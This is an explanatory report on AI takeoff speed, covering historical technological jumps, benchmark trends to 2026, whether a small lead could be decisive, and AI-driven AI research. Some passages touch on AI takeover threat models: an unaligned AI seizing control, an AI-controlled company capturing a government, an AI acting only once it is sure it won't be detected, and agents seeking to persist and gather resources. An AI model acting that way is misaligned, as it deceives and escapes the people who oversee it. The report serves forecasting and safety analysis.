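| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
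| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump, and a single event can affect several trends. When the researchers included smaller and less robust jumps, they counted 88 in 20 trends.

On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of its years, with short and long trends weighted equally. Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, but that figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data. Large, robust jumps still made up about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, because a single jump can equal centuries of ordinary improvement.

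These percentages measure different things. At 0.1% a year, a given trend has about a 1% chance of a large jump in any one decade. But the dispute about takeoff concerns one stretch of progress, from somewhat below human ability to somewhat above it, whenever that comes. The 14%, which Grace took to be the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large jump, is therefore more relevant, and it is far from negligible.

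The rate of jumps the researchers found is probably too high for technology in general, because they picked trends that they or others suspected of containing jumps. In 2015 they offered a bounty for suggestions. They therefore treated their frequencies as a loose upper bound, though they examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

Grace concluded that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had thought they were rare because so many of the cases people suggested turned out to be smooth. Later the group received better suggestions and found jumps where it had not been looking for them, so she decided that its earlier searches had not been very effective. One reader on the forum LessWrong returned to the study after about two years and was surprised by the number of jumps, because they had remembered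 the result as "discontinuities barely happen at all".

### How the measure affects the result

The size of a jump depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had followed a trend closer to a hyperbola. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and none of the smaller jumps in warship size reached ten years. Christiano also thinks world output follows a roughly hyperbolic trend, so he and someone who expects exponential growth could disagree about whether the same rise was a jump.

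Measuring jumps in years of progress also causes problems. Where a trend has almost stopped, a tiny advance can equal centuries of progress. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral was about four metres taller than any other structure then standing, and the study counted this as a jump of more than 100 years, although the researchers did not consider the case robust. In a fast-moving field, a jump worth five years of progress could transform the world yet be too small for the study to count.

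The number of jumps also varied greatly with the kind of trend. AI Impacts classed 16 of the 38 trends as "product features", meaning good qualities of a product that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other trends. Only three trends measured something like net value, with costs included, and none of them had a jump. This is what we would expect from the argument about effort and payoffs. But three trends are very few, and Grace thought their data were so poor that the researchers might easily have missed a jump.

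She also noticed that jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in that rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the material in the table and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump in AI should expect more fast progress, and rivals would have to match the new speed as well as close the gap.

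### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job as one unit of it. The best explosive of about the year 800 scored 0.5 and the best of 1942 scored 1.85, so if growth was exponential the score doubled about every 600 years. The early nuclear weapons scored around 4,500. Getting there from 1.85 takes about 11 doublings, or 6,800 years. (On a straight line it would take 3.8 million years, which again shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve.)

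AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and its bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion than ordinary explosives. The estimates are very uncertain, but they fit the example of the gun, since the enormous effort of building the bombs offset much of the gain.

A war planner would have cared more about power per unit of weight than about value for money, because power per unit of weight determines whether a single aircraft can destroy a city. No amount of money could have bought that ability a few years earlier. The case therefore supports the claim that effort makes value for money improve smoothly, but it also shows that a decisive weapon can appear without a sudden jump in value for money.

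Grace listed four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. The weapons used a newly discovered physical phenomenon and followed a sharp rise in spending. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was a threshold. By the time people understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale.

AI shares some of these features. Yudkowsky argues that it has a threshold like that of a chain reaction, and spending on it has risen steeply. Late understanding fits AI less well, because people have been trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s and investors know what success would be worth. But they might know the goal without knowing the method, as happened with superconductors. In 1957 physicists developed a theory that they took to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a material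 that superconducted at around that limit, and it belonged to a surprising class, ceramics that contain oxygen. A year later the record was above 90 kelvin. If nearly everyone in AI is wrong about which methods can work, their combined investment will not produce gradual progress toward the one that does.

### The flight across the Atlantic

Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Liners had gained about 15 knots in the 68 years before 1909, or 0.22 knots a year, and the record stood at 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of progress, the gain of 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. Subtracting the nine years since the last record gives the jump of 351 years.

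Aeroplanes had become fast gradually, though. The Wright brothers' first machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the best liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years while their range was too short for the crossing, so all of this progress appeared in the transatlantic record at once when their range reached about 1,600 miles.

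The first intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must go very fast to travel far. Grace roughly calculated that it would need about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route. The aeroplane record at the time was 288 knots, so any such missile that made the crossing would have beaten the record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace pointed out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and were bound to reach the necessary speed.

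Something similar could happen with AI. A system might improve for years at planning, programming and persuasion but remain too unreliable to work alone for a whole day. If it then became reliable enough, the amount of work it could do unsupervised would rise suddenly, even though none of its abilities had jumped. Observers who tracked each ability separately might see this coming. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that acts only once it is sure it won't be detected is similar, but in that case the developers may not be able to measure the ability that matters or know where the threshold is.

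### Jumps and dominance

A jump matters to the case for a decisive project only if it puts one group far ahead of the others. The study does not test whether past jumps did so. The researchers' working spreadsheet has a column for whether each jump led one faction to take over its sector, but they apparently never filled it in.

Grace's accounts of the ten cases suggest that such takeovers were uncommon. Several crews had gathered to attempt the Atlantic flight in 1919, and another aeroplane had crossed in stages a few weeks before Alcock and Brown. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss until its owners sold it. The Paris Gun could hit nothing smaller than a city, and the German army seems to have wanted it mainly for its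 effect on morale. After the breakthrough in superconductors, further discoveries quickly raised the record temperature to about 125 kelvin by 1988. The United States launched its first intercontinental missile in the same year as the Soviet Union.

Of the ten cases, only nuclear weapons resemble what supporters of a decisive project had in mind. For four years the United States was the only country that had them, and it did not use them to stop others from building their own. A single case, from trends chosen for their jumps, is weak evidence that AI will behave the same way. But nuclear weapons are also the case most like a race for a strategic technology, and nobody has shown that AI will develop more like bridges or pyramids.

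### Jumps in world output

Kokotajlo's search for exceptions to Christiano's output-doubling test was part of the same effort. Besides the borderline medieval case, AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent exceptions, both very old. World output seems to have doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It had probably also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, with no earlier doubling on record in as few as 24,000. The data for that period are sparse. Towards the end of the previous era, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

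The older case coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC. So one of the three great transitions on Hanson's list may have been a fast takeoff by the ratio in Christiano's test, though the Industrial Revolution was not. Christiano had originally said that crossing his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed out these cases, he agreed that he had been wrong, but he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look more gradual. Farming also took thousands of years to spread and involved many peoples, so it is not an example of a single group outclassing the rest of the world.

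### AlexNet and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One is the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin and helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts judged it only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was based on just two years of contest results, too few to support much of a conclusion. The other is the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, which rose so steadily that Grace found a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

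Chess is good evidence for Christiano's view. Programmers had worked on it for decades and could measure their progress exactly, and programs passed the best human players without a sudden jump in performance. AlexNet is harder to interpret because its lead in the contest was modest, but it persuaded researchers to switch methods, and much of what followed depended on that switch. A study of records would miss this kind of event. Grace added that two trends were a small sample, and that many people still believed that once AI can do something at all, it can soon do it fast.

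### The Mathematical Olympiad

After their debate in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which they could compare forecasts. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six very difficult problems. Christiano (2022) set out the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published that February. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

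Christiano also calculated how much evidence the result would provide. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and they give an event probabilities of 16% and 8%. If it happens, the observer should trust the first forecaster twice as much as the second, which is one bit of evidence because log₂(16/8) = 1. If it does not happen, the observer should trust the second only about 1.1 times as much as the first (92/84), which is about an eighth of a bit. He added that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully, so others could reasonably change their minds by less than this.

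*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced on 21 July 2025 that a Google DeepMind model had reached gold, two days after OpenAI published a similar result. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, noted that both companies' models scored 35 out of 42. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

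Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore the better one. Some readers doubted whether the result met every formal condition, but he had given a probability of at least 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and it did. Christiano's rule usually counts the sixth problem as the hardest, so that year's result did not refute his more confident prediction. He had explained that a program might reach gold in a lucky year by solving the more mechanical problems, and that silver or bronze would not surprise him.

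The forecasts were about how soon AI would reach a certain level, so they tested continuity only indirectly. Before the result, Christiano had written that a gold medal would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI could come sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The way AI reached gold fits his views better. According to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, Google's earlier system scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, but needed people or software to translate the problems into a formal language first. The 2025 model that won gold read them in ordinary English and finished within the normal time limit. Two rivals reached gold within days of each other.

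### A steady index and a steep benchmark

More recent measures of AI seem to give conflicting evidence on whether progress is smooth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published by Epoch, gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 for March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 for December 2024. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, at 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before.

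From GPT-5 to Astra the index rose 17 points in 13 months, almost exactly what the trend since 2024 would predict. Progress sped up in 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. At the earlier rate, the best score would now be some 17 points lower, so AI is about two years ahead of where someone would have expected in early 2024. That gap built up gradually, so under AI Impacts' method it would count as a change in the rate of progress, not a jump. The study counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. At 15 points a year, even a five-year jump would add 75 points, nearly twice the distance from GPT-4 to Astra.

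Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, looks completely different. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test, in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

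Part of the explanation is the shape of a percentage score. As a simple model, let *x* be a system's ability minus the difficulty of the test, and let the score be

1 / (1 + e^−x).

A system scores close to 0% when its ability is far below the difficulty of the test, and close to 100% when its ability is far above it. If *x* starts at −5.3 and rises by one every month, the score in successive months is 0.5%, 1.3%, 3.6%, 9%, 21%, 43% and 67%. Ability rises at a constant rate, but most of the increase in the score comes in the last three months.

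The real scores fit this pattern well. Converted back to *x*, they are −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, so *x* rose by about 1.1 a month in the first period and 1.0 in the second. Three scores from different companies' models cannot establish a trend, and a score near 0% is a very imprecise measure of ability. But the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% is compatible with steady improvement.

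Applying AI Impacts' method directly to the percentages also gives a small result. Between March and July the record rose by about 7.4 points a month. The next gain of 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months at that rate but took about six weeks, so Astra was roughly three months early. Like AlexNet's, this comparison is weak because there is almost no earlier data. The designers of a new benchmark choose tasks that existing systems fail, so the record starts near zero, and developers then have a reason to work on those tasks.

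The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects every company's models to the puzzles. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. That 37-point gap is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. Improving only the tools around an existing model could therefore cause a sudden rise in what it can do.

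A composite index hides most of these movements. At any time, systems have nearly mastered some of its tests and can barely begin others, and only scores on the tests in between are rising steeply. As one test levels off, another starts to rise, so the combined score rises steadily. Grace suggested a similar pattern in older technologies, where the top speed of one make of car should be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, which should in turn be jumpier than the top speed of all transport. She was not sure of this, because a fast-rising narrow trend can suddenly overtake the broad one, as aeroplanes overtook ships.

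The steady index is therefore good evidence that AI as a whole has not jumped since 2024, but weaker evidence against the jump Yudkowsky feared, in the ability to improve AI or to deceive its operators. Either ability could rise sharply with little effect on an average of many tests. A sharp rise in the ability to do AI research would show up in the index only later, when the systems it helped to build did better on the other tests.

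## Whether a small lead can still be decisive

The record of other technologies, and of AI since 2024, mostly favours progress without a large jump. Many people who accept this conclude that no single project could dominate the world, because some rival will always be close behind. Christiano argued more carefully in his 2018 essay that a twelve-month lead in AGI might give a project a decisive strategic advantage, but would be about as hard to get as building aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else, because the world would by then be moving so fast.

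In this comparison, a year's lead becomes as valuable as a thirty-year lead used to be, and as rare. But a lead could become more valuable without becoming equally hard to keep. If a company can keep an ordinary lead of a few months while progress speeds up, its project could be decisive without any break in the trend.

### Thirty years ahead of the world

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a small lead could well be decisive. He adopted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still gave a chance of at least 30% that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He feared that an unaligned AI in the leading project might take over the world, though he did not expect a group of people to do so. He thought that a project with a safe AI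 might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act of the kind MIRI had in mind.

Drawing on military history, Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also applied the chess rating scale to countries at war and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than it did then, a lead of between about four months and three years should be worth as much as those thirty years.

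Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy and admitted he was no historian. A country sent back from 1939 would also bring its factories, army and population. One reader pointed out that a single company sent back thirty years is a closer comparison, but thought Kokotajlo's claims still held.

The usual objection was that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it could use everyone else's published discoveries and keep its own secret. Suppose a hundred projects each make ten discoveries a year, and all but one of them publish everything. After a year, the secretive project can use 1,000 discoveries and each of the others can use 990, so it is ahead of them all despite having made only 1% of the discoveries.

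A secretive project has to prevent leaks and pay its bills. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy was much leakier than a single AI project. As for money, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

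He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in the takeoff, with the first a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales might then cut the lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. His multipliers give only 5 to 50 years. Six months would cover thirty years of progress only if the pace were at least 60 times faster, so this scenario requires a speed-up in the upper part of his range.

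Christiano objected that secrecy costs too much. Companies sell access to their technology because the revenue funds further progress. A project that sells nothing falls behind in computing power, and in a fast-growing economy the investors who could support it one year may be relatively poor three years later. He also thought that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

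This objection has force against a company that sells nothing. But another participant noted that Google sells the use of its search engine without revealing the algorithms, and an AI company can do the same. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies.

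### Why leads shrink

Kokotajlo later found a flaw in his argument that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. In the example above, the secretive project has ten discoveries that its rivals lack, but the rivals together make 990 a year, so they would need less than four days to make ten more. If everyone's research sped up tenfold, those ten secrets would give the project a lead of about nine hours. To keep the same lead in time, it would need ten times as many secrets.

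He explained the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Progress that everyone shares is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from this wind, the distance grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

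A simple formula covers both cases:

lead in years of progress at the old pace = normal lag × speed-up of progress ÷ speed-up of spreading.

"Spreading" here includes every way followers reach the leader's present level, whether by reading its papers, stealing its code or making the same discoveries themselves. Suppose the normal lag is four months and the length of the tasks AI can complete also doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace.

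| Speed-up of progress | Speed-up of spreading | Lag in calendar time | Time per doubling | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4 months | 4 months | 1 doubling |
| 10 times | none | 4 months | 12 days | 10 doublings |
| 10 times | 3 times | about 40 days | 12 days | 3.3 doublings |
| 10 times | 10 times | 12 days | 12 days | 1 doubling |

If the follower's AI can complete tasks that take a person an hour, the leader's can complete two-hour tasks in the first and last cases. In the second case it can complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Progress is perfectly smooth in all four cases. A lead of ten doublings would be a very different advantage from a lead of one, though the formula does not show whether it would be decisive.

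For a four-month lag to equal thirty years at today's pace, progress would have to speed up 90 times more than its spread does. A smaller ratio might be enough, because Kokotajlo's thirty years were years of ordinary industrial progress, and AI already advances much faster than that.

His correction removes the presumption that a company can hold on to its lead, but it does not show that leads will always shrink in proportion. He still believed that a shorter lead would be enough in a faster world, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage, because much less of its progress would be shared. He also noted that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was concerned that a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI,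 could take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than force.

In the end he was willing to predict only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past. One reason was that society might not speed up as much as technology, so leaks and imitation would lag behind. A reader of his original essay had made a similar point about stolen code, arguing that engineers might need more than a few months to learn to use it as skilfully as the people who wrote it. Another reader thought the engineers would learn faster too. The dispute about small leads depends heavily on how much society speeds up relative to technology, which has no good historical measure.

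### A takeoff that is both smooth and fast

Gradual improvement has produced great inequalities of power before. Rifles became only a little more accurate each decade, but countries that could manufacture them had a large advantage over those that could not.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how quickly a smooth takeoff could go. Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means businesses would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

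He measured the distance between these two points in effective compute, the amount of computation in the largest training run adjusted for the quality of its algorithms:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation, human investment alone raises effective compute about threefold a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. A more careful version, with further bottlenecks, takes about twelve. When he let AI take over a growing share of research and of other work, the estimate fell to about five years. Simulations that varied the uncertain inputs gave a median of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than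 12.5. He expected the next step, from AGI to AI far beyond human ability, to take less than a year.

The shorter the takeoff, the more a short lag could matter. If AI covers the distance at a steady rate in 2.9 years, a company four months behind the leader trails by about a ninth of the distance. If the takeoff lasts 0.8 years, the same company trails by about two fifths. If the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year, the leader could be more than a third of the way through it before the follower reaches AGI.

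Davidson assumed that abilities improve continuously as research effort grows, so his results are not evidence that they do. He also followed only the largest training run, so his results don't show how closely rivals would keep up. Most of the takeoffs in his model that last under a year have one of two causes. In some, developers quickly buy far more computation for one training run, which rich rivals can also do. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research before the takeoff begins, an advantage that one company can more easily keep to itself.

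In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still very steep. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* weakly predicts that a smooth takeoff will take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI will help build better AI throughout. If so, the conditions that make a large jump unlikely also make each month of lead more valuable.

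### How close the companies are in 2026

The best public models have replaced one another quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch's Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The top model has since changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was just over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. These figures fit a race in which nobody gets far ahead, though they count models and not companies, so a company replacing its own top model also counts as a change.

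The gaps between Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026 were small. The last column converts each gap into time at 15 points a year, the rate since April 2024 according to Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 2 months |
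| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 2.5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 3.4 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 6 months |

The scores are imprecise, and the true order of the first four could be different. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlaps with its range for Muse Spark (151.5 to 163.7).

Kimi K2.6, from a Chinese company, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months. The two estimates of the lag may differ because the frontier advances in steps. When a closed model first passes an open model's level, it can already be several points above it, which makes the gap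 in points look large compared with the time since the gap opened.

A lag of four to six months is strong evidence that nobody has a lead of several years in publicly known models. It also shows how fast capabilities spread at the present pace of progress, which is the "normal lag" in the formula. But the lag of open models is an average over a few months of fairly steady progress, and nobody has observed whether it shrinks when progress speeds up tenfold.

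An index like Epoch's also depends on what companies let outsiders see. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Companies have new models before the public does and can use them for research in the meantime. If a company went quiet in the way Kokotajlo imagined, it would seem from outside to have stopped improving, and the gap between public models would not measure its lead. AI's current contribution to AI research inside the companies is therefore the more important measurement.

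### AI research by AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) collects several figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on AI's role in AI development. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff also estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

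Companies can raise all these numbers without starting an explosion. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and a hundredfold increase may start from almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified model, it requires that

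return to research × research gain per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1.

The first factor compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be tripling every year, which makes the factor 1. For the third factor they used 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to Epoch's index. The second factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

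The estimate of the actual gain uses the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff and assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. Claude's score rose by 16 points between that month and the date of the fourfold figure, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, Anthropic's staff would have become about nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the researchers used it because even an overestimate falls short of the threshold. In a survey by METR, which tests AI abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2–4% per point. Speeding up engineers also raises research output less than proportionally, because research needs experiments and computing power as well as labour.

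The threshold is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that number and the same assumption about research effort, the required gain drops from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has lately grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold unless algorithms have improved correspondingly. The loop was probably not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, but the estimate does not rule out that it is getting close. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

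A feedback loop inside one company would help the leader most if it needed nothing from outside. Forethought, a research organisation, published two papers in 2025 on such a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. In one, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates imply that past software progress did not reinforce itself strongly enough to accelerate, so any acceleration would have to come from AI doing the research.

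A shortage of computing power could still hold the leader back. Better algorithms have so far brought larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so a company might need many more chips to benefit from its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute grows. The leader would then have to buy chips from the rest of the world and earn or raise the money for them, which restores much of Christiano's case against secrecy.

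AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. If a program that moves data between chips already runs at 50% efficiency, AI research can at most double its efficiency. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while and then stall when the remaining work is the kind AI does badly. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, than in all abilities. A company with a large lead only in narrow abilities would not necessarily gain much power over the world, though it might if its AI were very good at finding weaknesses in other people's software.

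If the loop did become self-sustaining in a broad range of abilities, a fixed lag could turn into an enormous gap. In Yudkowsky's equation from 2008, speed is proportional to 1/(*C* − *t*), where *C* is the date at which it would become infinite. A follower on the same curve, but a lag *L* behind, has a speed proportional to 1/(*C* + *L* − *t*). The leader is therefore faster by a factor of

1 + *L*/(*C* − *t*).

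With a lag of four months, the leader is 1.3 times as fast as the follower a year before *C*, twice as fast four months before and five times as fast one month before, though neither company ever makes a jump. Physical limits or a shortage of chips would end the growth long before *C*. If the follower could copy the leader's discoveries, the lag *L* would shrink. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power during an acceleration.

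*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, much like Yudkowsky's *k*, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In this model, a company can pass the critical value of 1 before its progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1. Rivals and governments that follow only public scores could therefore fail to notice that the leader has passed 1 until it is already pulling away.

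## AI as a set of services

What a project can do with a lead depends on the kind of AI it has. The second premise of the case for a decisive project is that the critical capability belongs to one general agent. Eric Drexler, who was known for his work on nanotechnology and was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this was the wrong picture of advanced AI. He began circulating his argument in December 2016, more than a year before Christiano's essay, and the institute published it as a 200-page report in January 2019.

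Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people had modelled advanced AI on human decision-makers because human minds were the only high-level intelligence they knew. By 2019 they could look instead at real AI systems, which research teams built and which each performed some task, such as translating text or steering a car. Drexler expected this to continue until AI could do every task people do, and do it far better, without anyone having to build a single all-purpose agent. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

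### What counts as a service

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) described a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

The limits matter because, as Bostrom argued, an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to stay in operation, gather resources and increase its abilities, since all of these help it reach the goal. A translation program with ten seconds to finish a page has no use for resources that arrive after the deadline. Shah noted that such behaviour could still appear if it helped with the task before time ran out.

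Drexler often used translation as an example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, but it would still only translate text. Drexler saw no reason why knowledge alone should make it plan for anything else.

He also distinguished the ability to learn from the ability to perform. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. In people the two abilities go together, but developers can train an AI system and then release a fixed version that no longer learns. They can test that version thoroughly because it will not change in use.

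Some services are agents. In a talk, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars among them because a car has to plan and make decisions. He considered agents useful products of AI development but not necessary for it.

The services become "comprehensive" because one of them creates new services. If someone needs a job done that no existing system can do, a development service trains a new system or combines several old ones. The collection is then generally intelligent, though no single part has to be.

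### Research without a self-improving agent

If AI can eventually automate every human task, Drexler argued, it can automate AI research too, because that work also consists of tasks people do. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a problem, define a range of possible designs and decide how to score them. A program then searches for a design with a high score.
2. They automate part of this work. By 2018 programs could already design some neural networks better than people could, although people still defined the range to search.
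3. Developers put the improved designs and training methods into new AI systems, including the ones that help with research.
4. With these systems, researchers automate further tasks. They can test each new idea faster, and they need fewer ideas of their own.
5. Eventually AI services do all the research, and people no longer limit its speed.

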